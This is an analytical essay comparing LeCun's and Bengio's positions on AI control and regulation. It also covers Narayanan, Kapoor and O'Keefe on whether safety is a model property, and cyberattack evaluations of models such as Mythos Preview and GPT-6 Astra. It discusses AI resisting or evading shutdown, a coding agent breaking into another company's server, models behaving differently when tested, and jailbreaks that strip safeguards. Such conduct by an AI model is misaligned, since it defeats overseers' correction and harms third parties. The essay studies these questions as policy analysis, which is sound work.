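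Byrnes admits that he had to guess at the details. In LeCun's paper, the cost module takes in the system's description of the world instead of raw video, which may remove the trick with the texture. But the system learns that description from data and can change it as it learns more, so a fixed formula for harm could be applied to inputs whose meaning has shifted. Byrnes shows that nobody has written down costs that would make a very capable planner safe, but not that doing so is impossible.

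The 2022 design itself also weakens the guarantee. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum, u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …, and a module called the configurator sets the weights so that the system can concentrate on different goals at different times. Training can't change the formula for a guardrail, but the configurator could reduce the guardrail's weight to almost zero. Meta AI listed how to build and train the configurator among the questions still open. A designer could, and presumably should, hold the guardrails' weights constant.

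The other feature is a fast mode for familiar tasks. Planning is slow, and the system can plan only one complex task at a time, so in LeCun's design it trains a separate module to imitate the planner's decisions. That module then chooses actions directly from what the system perceives. According to the paper, this mode uses neither the world model nor the cost. A guardrail therefore affects the fast mode only through the examples the module learned from, which is very close to what LeCun criticises in language models.

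I would trust such guardrails on a robot arm in a factory, where engineers can list the dangers and measure them.

 For an agent that can write software and deal with strangers, controllability is so far a research goal.

### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

LeCun also expects control to be easy because he thinks intelligence doesn't produce a wish to dominate. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave humans and other social animals drives to survive and compete for status, and that a machine, which didn't evolve, would have these drives only if someone built them in. LeCun told the Financial Times in 2023 that intelligence and the wish to dominate don't go together even among humans, since the smartest people are rarely the ones in charge.

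This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine will want power simply because it is clever. But most researchers who worry about losing control make a different argument, called instrumental convergence. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has plenty of resources. Byrnes quotes a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". If a robot can foresee that someone may switch it off before it delivers the coffee, it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

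Byrnes applies the argument to LeCun's list of costs, which includes hunger, meaning a low battery. If the world model predicts that people might not recharge the robot, plans in which the robot secures its own power will have lower costs than plans in which it depends on people.

LeCun replied to Russell in a public exchange in 2019 that it would be extremely stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that designers would add terms to the objective as safeguards. That may be right, but it makes his argument about dominance depend on those safeguards. A machine's lack of a natural drive to dominate makes little difference, whether or not designers can write an objective that reliably keeps a planner from resisting shutdown.

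### From the tool view to the law

Even if AI models are neutral tools, it doesn't follow that the law should regulate only their applications, as LeCun proposes. Guns are the standard example of a neutral tool, and American law still requires manufacturers to put serial numbers on them and forbids them to make guns that metal detectors can't find. Lawnmowers are neutral too, and federal rules require the blade of a walk-behind mower to stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the handle. In both cases the user supplies the purpose, but the manufacturer can prevent some of the harm more cheaply than millions of users can.

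LeCun gave an example himself when he told Manyika he was proud that neural networks had made automatic emergency braking possible, and that the systems had become mandatory in Europe and cut frontal collisions by 40 percent. European law requires car makers to install the systems before anyone drives the car. LeCun could reply that a car is a product with a known purpose, while a model is not. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns how general a model is, not its neutrality, which is the same as a gun's.

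LeCun can also defend his principle without assuming that people can control models. Howard makes a similar argument. He says that the capabilities of general-purpose models are "not amenable to control" and concludes that the law should set requirements for finished systems, which a company can at least test and have a person oversee.

Another defence is political. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He fears that a few companies would control what everyone reads. Someone who shares that fear could want open releases even if some released models misbehave, just as people defend a free press even though it prints some lies.

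So LeCun's principle can still hold if people can't control models, but his argument for it becomes considerably weaker. Its first step, that AI harms people when someone puts it to a particular use, fails. If an employee asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent breaks into another company's server to copy a file it needs, the employee has put the agent to an ordinary use, and the harm comes from how the agent did the task. If the same thing happens while the developer is testing the agent, as it did at Hugging Face, there isn't yet an application to regulate.

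Two other steps in the argument are also weaker. A regulator who tests a diagnostic tool against its purpose learns less if the tool may behave differently outside the test. Existing law also has a gap, because hacking statutes generally punish people who intend to break in, and the employee did not intend to. The victim might sue for negligence, but would have to show who was careless. None of this affects LeCun's claims that rules on developers slow research and burden small companies, but he would have to argue that these harms outweigh a larger benefit than he has acknowledged.

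Controllability can also support the case for regulating development. If designers can build reliable guardrails into a system, a legislature can require them to do so and hold them responsible when they don't. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun compares AI safety with aeroplane safety and says that major harm is extremely unlikely if engineers do their work properly. In aviation, governments check that work. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new type of jet engine separately from the aircraft that will use it, so even the maker of a component has to satisfy the regulator before passengers fly.

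Open release makes this view of models as tools harder for LeCun to defend. His guardrails are immutable only in that training doesn't change them. A person with the code can still delete a cost or set its weight to zero. The guardrails might therefore prevent accidents among people who leave them in place, but they wouldn't stop a thief who downloads the model.

### The models people already use

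LeCun recommends replacing large language models (LLMs) with his design, partly because he thinks nobody can make LLMs reliably safe. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, which Language Log transcribed, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design". He contrasted this with safety by fine-tuning, "which is the case for LLMs".

In April 2026, LeCun complained that companies were building agents on models that almost never predict the outcome of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He called this "a very bad way to produce an action" and added that it might be dangerous.

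These statements are surprising from LeCun, who holds that AI systems do what people design them to do. His legal principle covers today's language models, and he stated it a year before he published the design, so the design can't justify leaving the developers of those models unregulated.

His best reply is that language models are too limited to do great harm. At Sciences Po in September 2026 he called them "very limited in their capabilities", and Alliancy reports that he considered mass cyberattacks and AI-directed bioterrorism unrealistic in the short term. He thinks only an AI superior to humans could cause the dangers Amodei describes, and he expects such an AI eventually, but not within three years. On this view, today's models are hard to control but weak, and by the time machines are powerful, they will have a design that people can control.

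That position is consistent, but it holds only if both halves are true and the timing works out. The evidence for the first half is mixed. LeCun mostly judges language models by how well they understand the physical world compared with humans, and they do badly. But an agent doesn't need that understanding to break into a computer network, which consists of software and text. In his remark at Brown, LeCun also treats the limits of these models as a source of danger, because an agent that can't foresee what it will do may do damage by accident. He can reconcile the two statements by saying that the accidents will be small, but then he needs evidence about how much damage such agents can do, and his views on the path to human-level intelligence don't provide it.

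The timing is also uncertain. LeCun acknowledged to Manyika that some systems are no longer pure language models, because they generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, which he considers a primitive form of search. But companies can keep improving this method without adopting his guardrails, which would make language models more powerful and leave them as hard to control as he says they are. The reporter for Alliancy suggested that the world models LeCun wants to build are the ones people should fear.

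LeCun could give up the claim that today's models are weak and still keep part of his principle. The law can forbid people to use an unreliable component where failure would be serious, such as in setting drug doses or running a power grid. His criticism of language models is a good argument for this kind of use-based rule, which works best when the danger depends on where someone installs the model. But an agent with internet access can cause harm far from where its owner deployed it, and a rule for hospitals and power companies would not apply to that owner.

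## Bengio's case for duties on developers before deployment

If a company's coding agent breaks into a stranger's server, rules for hospitals and power grids don't protect the stranger. Bengio wants the law to apply earlier, to the developer that trained the agent's model. He made this case to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, two months before LeCun testified for Meta. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he asked governments to require safety analysis and independent audits of powerful AI systems, starting before developers train them.

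### The meaning of dual-use

Bengio's argument depends on AI being dual-use, a term with a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, a dual-use item has both civil and military applications. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, quote the US export rules, which add terrorism and weapons of mass destruction to the military applications. In the wide sense, a technology is dual-use if people can use it for good or bad ends.

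The narrow sense of "dual-use" leaves out too much for Bengio's purposes, because a gang that locks a hospital's computers for ransom is neither an army nor a terrorist group. The wide sense covers almost everything, including kitchen knives and Ng's electric motor. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be very strange to hold their manufacturers responsible.

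Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest narrowing the wide sense by scale, so that a technology counts as dual-use only if it has a "demonstrable potential for large-scale harm" through malevolent or negligent use. Bengio's argument depends on this narrower sense, because he reserves his strictest rules for models that could cause a catastrophe. He seems to use the wide sense when he says that "tools are dual use by nature" in Information Age's *Yoshua Bengio – 'Powerful tech will yield concentration of wealth'*, but he adds that more powerful tools bring greater responsibility. So for his argument, a dual-use model is one that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. LeCun could accept that definition and still deny that any current model meets it.

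### From competence to danger

Bengio distinguishes between what a system is trying to achieve and how good it is at achieving things. He compares this to a contract between two companies. The contract states what Company A wants, and Company B's competence determines how well it does the work. If A rewrites the contract, B is as competent as before. His argument then goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system's competence is separable from its goals in the same way.
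2. A user can change the goal by changing the instructions. Someone who can ask a model to summarise a report can ask it to write disinformation instead.
3. A model that is competent enough to do a great deal of good can therefore do comparable harm.
4. As models improve, more people without any expertise gain the ability to do such harm.
5. Some of these harms would be too severe to correct afterwards, so governments must act beforehand on the conditions that make them possible.

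For the third step, he cited a model trained on molecular biology data, which one person could use to design medicines and another to design a chemical weapon. For the fourth, he cited non-experts who had gotten GPT-4 to give advice on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. He also mentioned AutoGPT, a program that turned a question-answering model into a system that could act on the internet without a person approving each action.

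The first two steps are close to the tool view's neutrality claim, that a model has no purpose of its own and the user supplies one. LeCun concludes that the law should focus on the user. Bengio draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because if any user can supply any goal, a developer can't count on every user to supply a good one. Someone who accepts neutrality still has to decide whether the law can deal with bad users in time.

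Developers try to prevent step 2 by training their models to refuse harmful requests. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, which he gave to a Senate forum in December 2023, Bengio argued that people can easily undo this training, a point Ng later made against SB 1047. Someone had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, and researchers had found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question.

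Step 3 is weaker because many useful abilities have no dangerous counterpart of the same size, even though designing medicines and designing poisons require similar knowledge. A model that translated every language perfectly would do enormous good, and it is hard to see how anyone could use it to kill a million people. Even with the right knowledge, a would-be poisoner also needs equipment and has to avoid the police. In December Bengio's version of the step was that greater capability would probably bring "correspondingly greater harm". He also noted that one ability can be enough, since a model that could invent a deadly, contagious virus would be a grave danger even if it did badly at other tasks. That suggests regulators should look for particular abilities rather than general competence, and experiments are needed to find out whether current models have those abilities.

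### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

Bengio told the senators about three scenarios that worried him. One was misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. His most extreme example was a system that orders DNA from biotechnology companies over the internet and hires people who assemble a deadly virus without realising what they are making.

When an AI malfunctions, it is still a tool, but it does harm by failing. A lender's algorithm might be biased against people of colour because its training data were biased or its designers didn't consider the problem. Bengio also feared that officers in a nuclear crisis would follow a computer's subtly wrong advice, since people tend to trust advice from computers.

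Loss of control begins when a system has a goal that includes or implies keeping itself running. If someone then tries to turn it off, the system may resist. Russell's quip about fetching the coffee rests on the same reasoning, but Bengio also explains why designers can't easily rule this out. He thinks designing a goal for an AI is very much like writing a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, so a company can obey the letter of it and exploit the gaps. People tend to close loopholes only after someone has exploited them, and a powerful enough system could do irreparable harm the first time it exploits one.

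In December he added a slower version, in which organisations hand more and more decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper than their staff. A use-based rule could prevent some of this by requiring a person to make certain decisions.

Someone who rejects the loss-of-control scenario entirely, as LeCun does for today's models, still has to address the other two. Of these, misuse is the better argument for early duties. A terrorist will ignore a rule on how to use a model, but the developer can decide who gets access and screen users' requests. Shops restrict sales of concentrated nitric acid for the same reason.

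Malfunction is a weaker argument for duties on developers, because rules on use can deal with many failures. A banking regulator can test a lending algorithm for bias without involving the developer of the underlying model, and a government can keep unreliable software out of nuclear command. Malfunction supports a duty on the developer mainly when a fault arises in training and the companies that build on the model can't find or repair it. If a hundred banks rent the same flawed model, it is easier for the developer to fix it than for every bank to work around it.

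Bengio agrees with LeCun that people are involved whenever AI causes harm, writing that human involvement "plays a critical role", whether through research, negligence or the AI's influence on someone. But he counts developers among the people whose behaviour the law should change.

### Four conditions for major harm

To find places where governments could intervene, Bengio listed four conditions that lead to major harm:

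- Access is about who can use or modify a powerful system, and under what rules. Few people may fly a passenger jet, and governments choose them for their skill and trustworthiness.
- Misalignment is a gap between how the system acts and how its operators intend it to act, or what society's values permit.
- Raw intellectual power is the system's ability to understand the world and make plans. It depends on algorithms, computing power and data.
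- Scope of actions is what the system can affect, directly or through people, and how well society can limit the damage. A system that controls weapons can do more harm than one that controls a building's heating.

Bengio proposed measures for each condition but often didn't specify who should carry them out or when. Italicized entries in the table are inferences from his proposals.

| Condition | Measures Bengio proposed | Who can act | When |
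|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Licences for people and companies with access to highly capable systems | Governments; *the developer, while it alone holds the weights* | *Before release, and during use if the weights stay private* |
| Misalignment | Safety analysis, independent audits, bans on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe | Developers, independent auditors and governments | Before training, before deployment and during use |
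| Raw intellectual power | Ethics boards in laboratories, registration of models trained with a large amount of computation | University and company laboratories, governments; *suppliers of chips* | *Research and training* |
| Scope of actions | Limits on a system's use of the internet and other tools, screening for dangerous requests | *The developer during tests; the deployer afterwards; companies an agent might exploit, such as DNA suppliers* | *Testing and deployment* |

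Bengio's scheme extends well beyond developers. A bank that runs a coding agent can do more than the developer to limit the agent's scope, for example by refusing to connect it to live accounts. Howard's proposed duties for large systems would also fit within this scheme.

But a developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its influence over access, misalignment and scope, which helps explain why Bengio is so strict about open release. In December 2023 he wrote that "a regulator and not the CEO of a company" should decide whether a powerful model could be open-sourced. LeCun had left that question open in his Senate testimony.

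Bengio called the conditions choke points, but blocking one of them doesn't always prevent harm. For example, a system that obeys a terrorist perfectly is dangerous because it does what its operator intends. Bengio's definition of alignment includes society's values, so he can still call this system misaligned, but then a model has to refuse some of its users and somebody has to decide which ones. He asked how and by whom those values would be "legitimately established", but didn't answer.

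### What developers would have to do

Bengio wanted developers to document how they built a system and analyse its safety before training, before deployment and for as long as people use it. Independent auditors could then check the records and safety procedures against mandatory standards. He wanted more scrutiny than governments apply to drugs, transport or nuclear power. He also proposed licences for the most capable models.

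In December Bengio went further and wrote that if a model could be catastrophically dangerous, the burden of proof should be on its developer to show that it will be safe "prior to full training and deployment". If tests left it unclear whether a model could help someone release a pathogen, the developer could still deploy it under a rule that required the government to prove the danger. Under Bengio's proposal the developer would have to wait, which would give it a strong reason to pay for better safety research.

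Bengio, like LeCun, drew a comparison with new drugs. But a general-purpose model has no equivalent of the disease a drug is meant to treat, so developers could prove it safe only against a list of specific dangers, and that list might be incomplete.

Proof before training is harder still because, as Bengio acknowledged, developers often don't know a system's properties until they have built it. He suggested using the amount of computation as a proxy, so regulators could leave small training runs mostly alone and examine large ones. A developer could at least describe the abilities it expects, how it will protect the weights and what test results would make it stop.

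How much this would slow AI down depends on the standard of proof. Requiring developers to test a model and publish the results would cause fairly little delay. But a duty to prove that nobody could lose control of it might amount to a ban, since Bengio told the Senate in July 2023 that no advanced system was "demonstrably safe" against loss of control. LeCun's complaint about slower research is much stronger against this second duty. Bengio told Information Age that he would accept slower technological progress if greater safety required it.

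Some of Bengio's proposals would also regulate research directly. Besides the ethics boards, he wanted strict requirements or bans on developing highly advanced AI with methods that can give a system its own goals, such as reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. These restrictions would stay in place until there was clear evidence of safety. A legislature could adopt the pre-deployment duties he proposed without restricting research in this way, and its position would then be much closer to LeCun's position on products.

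Bengio also supports rules on how AI is used. In the same interview, he said that companies deploying AI have their own responsibility and should stay liable for decisions that cause harm. His Senate proposals included labels for AI-generated content and closer monitoring of what biotechnology companies share and create. Evidence that use-based rules work well is therefore consistent with his position. LeCun's position is harder to defend, because he has to show that such rules are enough without duties on research and release.

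### Why he would not wait for harm

Companies usually learn from accidents, and courts usually compensate victims after the harm is done. Bengio doubts that this would work for the worst harms from AI, partly because no payment can restore a population after harm as severe as a pandemic.

Bengio doesn't claim to know how likely an AI catastrophe is. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) appeal to the precautionary principle. They take it to mean that when a harm could be extreme and its likelihood is unknown, people should evaluate the risk carefully before taking it. They compare AI with geoengineering and with experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio also cites a survey of nearly 3,000 published machine-learning researchers, in which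 between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey shows that the worry is common in the field, but machine-learning researchers have no track record of predicting such outcomes.

LeCun could use the precautionary principle too, because a delay might postpone a cancer drug or a method for making AI safer, and nobody knows how likely those losses are either. Bengio's best answer is that a society can usually recover from a delay but not from extinction. That is a good argument for duties on models that might plausibly cause a global catastrophe, but a weak one for duties on a model whose worst likely failure is a biased loan decision or a corrupted database.

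Some mistakes can't be reversed after deployment, which is a separate problem from how severe they are. Once someone has published a model's weights, the developer can't correct a mistake in every copy. Bengio also fears that a system could copy itself to other computers to avoid a shutdown. He argues that developers might not unplug a dangerous system, a safeguard people often suggest, because they might be unscrupulous or earning too much from the system to want to. He therefore wants an off-switch that a regulator can trigger, though this would work only on computers that the regulator knows about.

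He also worried that legislators would be too slow. In 2023 he thought AI might match humans at most mental tasks in anywhere from a few years to a couple of decades. If it took only five years, he thought, scientists and regulators would probably not have enough time to prepare.

Another reason to put duties on developers is that people can't see what a model has learned. Bengio wrote in December 2023 that "we cannot verify exactly which goals" training embeds in a system. A bank that rents a model through an API knows even less, because it can test its own chatbot but can't examine the model's weights or training records.

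This reason also creates a difficulty for Bengio, because if the developer can't verify the model's goals either, it is unclear what would count as proof of safety. The developer still has advantages over its customers, because it can study the weights, compare versions from different stages of training and test the model without its filters. These advantages are good reasons to make the developer do the testing, but they don't guarantee that the tests will find the problem.

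### How his view has changed

Bengio's 2025 paper is concerned more with whether a model acts as an agent than with how much it knows. Bengio and colleagues describe three things that make a system more of an agent: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to it) and goal-directedness. A brilliant person who is completely paralysed, for example, has intelligence but no affordances. These two correspond closely to raw intellectual power and scope of actions in his Senate testimony. Goal-directedness offers a new approach to misalignment, because a developer who can't give a system the right goals might build one without any goals.

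They call this design Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use the theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could also guard an ordinary agent by estimating the probability that each action would cause harm and blocking the action if the risk was too high. Like LeCun's planner, Scientist AI would rely on a model of the world to foresee harm and would fail where that model was wrong, but unlike the planner, it wouldn't pursue goals of its own. The paper is a research plan, so these advantages are still mostly theoretical.

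Bengio is therefore trying to build something much closer to a tool than the agents that companies now sell. He and his colleagues write that the degree of agency can help distinguish "the dangerous competitor and the useful tool". But someone could still ask Scientist AI how to build a weapon, carry out the first step, report the result and ask what to do next. The person and the machine together would then work like an agent. The paper calls for legal and technical safeguards against this kind of misuse, which is very hard to reconcile with the idea that neutral tools leave developers with nothing to do.

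The paper also gives a reason to doubt tests before deployment. A system would pass them if it had learned a goal that produces good behaviour during training and testing but different behaviour in use, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, warns that this testing is becoming harder because models increasingly recognise when someone is studying them, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'*. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it doesn't endorse the duties Bengio proposes. Speaking for himself, Bengio told Transformer that AI's ability to help hackers had grown much faster than defenders' ability to detect and block them.

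His demands have become more urgent since. In September 2026 he said that governments might be near a turning point on regulation, as The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026) reports. Three weeks later, in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers, he doubted that enough regulation would arrive in time, even though the companies were asking for it. He also wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Nobody can reduce a risk to zero, so legislators would find his 2023 standard much more useful. It asked developers to show that a system was "sufficiently safe", which engineers can at least try to do.

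On 13 October, Bengio joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in calling for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the signatories wanted developers to keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also wanted a registry of serious security incidents and considered voluntary commitments inadequate. Isolation limits what a system can do while the developer is still testing it, so it helps even when the tests miss something.

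LeCun did not sign. He attributes the recent incidents to engineering failures, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*. That disagreement matters less to this proposal than it seems to, because a standard for test environments is a sensible response if developers are building bad ones.

### Who would control the most capable models

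LeCun's most serious objection to limits on access is that they concentrate power. If only a few licensed organisations are allowed to hold the most capable models, everyone else depends on those organisations for information, software and perhaps defence. Bengio raised the same problem in July 2023, asking how governments could regulate access without leaving AI to "a few unelected individuals" and large companies.

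Bengio takes the danger of concentrated power as seriously as LeCun does. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he imagined a few countries and companies using AI to dominate the rest of the world, even after they had learned to control it. He also acknowledged that open weights share power and speed up safety research, and said his own group used open models. But he thinks that once models are capable enough, releasing them openly replaces this danger with another, because nobody can then keep them from terrorists.

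Bengio's reply is to restrict access and govern the organisations that have it. In the July testimony, he proposed requiring a substantial share of the licensed organisations to spread the benefits, through public funding or duties to the global public. He then suggested several government-funded, non-profit laboratories in different democracies. Their boards would include independent academics, members of civil society and representatives of other countries. If one laboratory lost control of its AI or a dictator seized it, the others could use theirs to defend themselves. He also told Information Age that governments should strengthen antitrust law and redistribute wealth.

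This reply shows that access can be restricted without leaving control to a handful of companies. But having several laboratories gives thieves more places to steal from, and the laboratories' defensive AI would help only if somebody had learned to control it. Governments could also abuse their influence over the laboratories. Bengio recognises this danger, and wants international treaties and checks to stop any person, company or government from using such AI to seize power. He expects these could take years to negotiate.

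Timing is the main weakness of Bengio's reply. A legislature can introduce licences in one session but can't create a network of international laboratories that quickly. If the licences came first, existing companies would hold the permitted models and could entrench themselves before the laboratories opened. The public alternative is still small. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany in 2026, which is at the low end of what it costs to build one leading model from scratch. Bengio also has a stake in this argument, since LawZero would benefit from public money for safer AI.

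The objection is much weaker against the duties that don't restrict access. A developer can document its work, submit to an audit and isolate its tests without gaining an exclusive right to build AI. Legislators who share LeCun's fear of monopoly could start with those duties and reserve limits on access for models that prove exceptionally dangerous in tests.

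## Whether the danger lies in capability or in use

Bengio wants developers to test a model before anyone deploys it, which assumes that testers can find the danger by examining the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think testers usually can't. Ng took his conclusion about motors and blenders from them, but their own argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is better than the one about the motor because it explains why a model can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one.

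### What the model cannot see

Criminals who send phishing emails try to trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to a particular person using public information. But the text of such an email is ordinary. It might say that a project has an urgent deadline and that the recipient needs to open the attached file. The harm comes from the file, which the criminal has no reason to show to the model.

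A model can respond only to what it receives, so if a thief and an office manager make the same request, it will refuse them equally often. A developer who wanted to block nine out of ten of these phishing emails would therefore block nine out of ten honest reminders about deadlines. More safety training doesn't help, because the requests don't differ in any way the model could learn to detect. The thief doesn't need a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to break its rules, to obtain the deadline email. Jailbreaks are a separate problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might be able to fix.

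They make the same argument about disinformation. On social media, they report, true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask a model that produces only true statements to summarize news stories, then add the misleading context himself. Similarly, a would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask about laboratory work that any bioengineer does, so a model that was certain not to help him would have to refuse bioengineers too.

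Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use what it produces. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them, and companies have been improving both for a couple of decades. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* supports this view by pointing out that the people who know how to prevent a harm often work outside the companies that develop models. A bank's fraud department, for example, probably knows more about stolen accounts than an AI laboratory does.

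The argument is sound when harmless and harmful requests are identical, but they often differ. An office manager, for example, is unlikely to want ten thousand deadline reminders addressed to strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and they expect that a model's host can spot misuse in an account's past requests much more easily than it can make the model judge each request as it arrives.

### The limits they set

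The essay's title is stronger than its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and they think their reasoning applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They exclude the harm people suffer by relying on a model's bad medical or legal advice, and agree that studying the model itself makes sense in those cases. They also don't claim that red teaming or safety training is useless.

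Even for misuse, they allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse to produce them without further context. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another exception. Child-safety groups already classify models by what they can do, regardless of who is using them. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, Thorn and All Tech Is Human separated models that can generate child sexual abuse material from those that cannot.

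Narayanan and Kapoor first listed a further exception, sexual images of adults made without their consent. A reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person in the picture consented, so it can refuse these images only by refusing all intimate images. They agreed and withdrew the example, but added that many developers sensibly refuse to generate any nudes, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

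That correction is a considerable concession. The model has equally little information in both cases, so its lack of information can't determine whether a developer should act. The cases differ in how much useful work people lose when the developer blocks harmful work.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also propose a role for red teams that fits Bengio's proposals fairly well. They want red teams to stop asking whether anyone could misuse a model, since someone always could, and to find out what attackers will soon be able to do with the best models. Their example is an AI system that carries out a whole cyberattack, from gathering information on social media to taking over an account, stealing data and hiding the traces. They want early warning of such a system so that people can prepare.

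They propose that third parties lead this work because developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. A company that discovers its model can automate hacking, and cannot prevent this, must either hold the model back or admit that it is knowingly releasing a tool for criminals. This argument gives little support to the view that the law should leave developers alone.

### O'Keefe's reply and a test for each hazard

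Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor make a number of important points and some incorrect ones. In his view, some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, and others at the level of the system or deployment setting. He thinks finding the right place for each measure takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either level are unhelpful.

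Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, they could accept most of this. The disagreement is about how many exceptions there are, and O'Keefe's summary of his position doesn't include a rule for recognising them.

The way engineers argue that something is safe suggests a rule for when the application matters. McDermid and colleagues describe several arguments that a developer might make to a regulator, including "inability", the argument that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. If that is true, nobody needs to know the application to rule out that hazard. If the model can cause the outcome, the danger also depends on where the model is kept and who uses it, so a model that might be harmless in a sealed laboratory could be disastrous if stolen.

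So whether a model can cause a particular harm depends on the model itself, but if it can, its safety depends on the conditions in which it is used. O'Keefe is right wherever developers can remove the harmful ability without losing too much of the useful one. If they can't, they may still be able to limit who can use the harmful ability, but only while they control the weights.

It also matters whether the model adds any danger. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Removing an ability from a model achieves little if criminals can get the same help just as easily from a search engine. Combining the two considerations gives four cases.

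| | The model adds little risk | The model adds a lot of risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can remove the harmful ability cheaply | Removal does no great harm or good | The developer should remove it before release |
| Removing the harmful ability also removes the useful one | Ordinary defences and rules on use are enough | The developer should limit access while others prepare defences |

Phishing emails belong mostly in the bottom left. Criminals wrote them long before language models existed, and no developer can remove a model's ability to write them without removing its ability to write emails. Models add some risk by making phishing emails easier to tailor, but email scanners deal with those emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have the stronger argument on phishing. That would change if models made phishing so much more effective that scanners and banks could no longer contain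 it.

Sexual images of children belong in the top right. An image generator has no legitimate need to produce them, and its developer can choose which pictures to train it on. O'Keefe's position is clearly better for this hazard.

### Cyberattacks

Narayanan and Kapoor asked for early warning of automated cyberattacks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided something close to it in April 2026. The institute had built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack that starts with surveying the network and ends with taking it over. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10.

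With so few attempts, the improvement from three to six could easily be luck. The simulated network also had no defenders to notice the attack and respond, so the results don't show how the model would do against a well-guarded company. But completing the attack even once means the model can connect a long series of steps without a person to guide it.

A rough calculation shows why this ability is so hard to remove. Suppose the model has the same probability p of succeeding at each of the attack's 32 steps, and that the steps are independent. It then completes the attack with probability p³², which is 0.3 when p = 0.963 and 0.6 when p = 0.984. On these assumptions, an improvement of only about two percentage points in reliability at each step doubles the number of attacks the model completes.

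A developer who wanted to cut the success rate of attacks to 1% would have to lower p to about 0.87, which would make the model fail roughly one step in seven. But a coding agent that unreliable would also complete only about 1% of legitimate jobs of the same length, so nobody would buy it.

The steps in a real attack differ in difficulty, and some have fewer honest uses than others. A developer could try to make a model bad at stealing passwords or hiding its tracks while leaving it good at everything else. That would inconvenience the security testers whom companies pay to attack their own networks, and it might not stop skilled criminals, who could do those steps themselves and use the model for the rest.

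When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to exploit security flaws, and that this ability had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. It added that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. This makes sense, because anyone who wants to repair or exploit a flaw has to find it first.

Anthropic is describing its own product and has an obvious reason to deny that it trained the model to hack. Its account also doesn't prove that the hacking ability can't be removed, since even an unintended ability might be separable from the others. But if Anthropic is right, any developer that builds an excellent programming model should expect it to be good at hacking too, whatever the developer intended.

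In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Neither criterion mentions an application. OpenAI judged the model by what it can do, as Bengio thinks regulators should.

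The designation is OpenAI's judgment of its own model, so it is weaker evidence than an outside test. A company might exaggerate a model's power to impress customers. But OpenAI also gave something up by restricting the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic had similarly offered Mythos Preview at first only to selected organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws.

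Both companies therefore withheld an ability that they couldn't easily remove. This is hard to describe as a rule about an application, because the companies were deciding who could use a general-purpose model before anyone had built a product on it.

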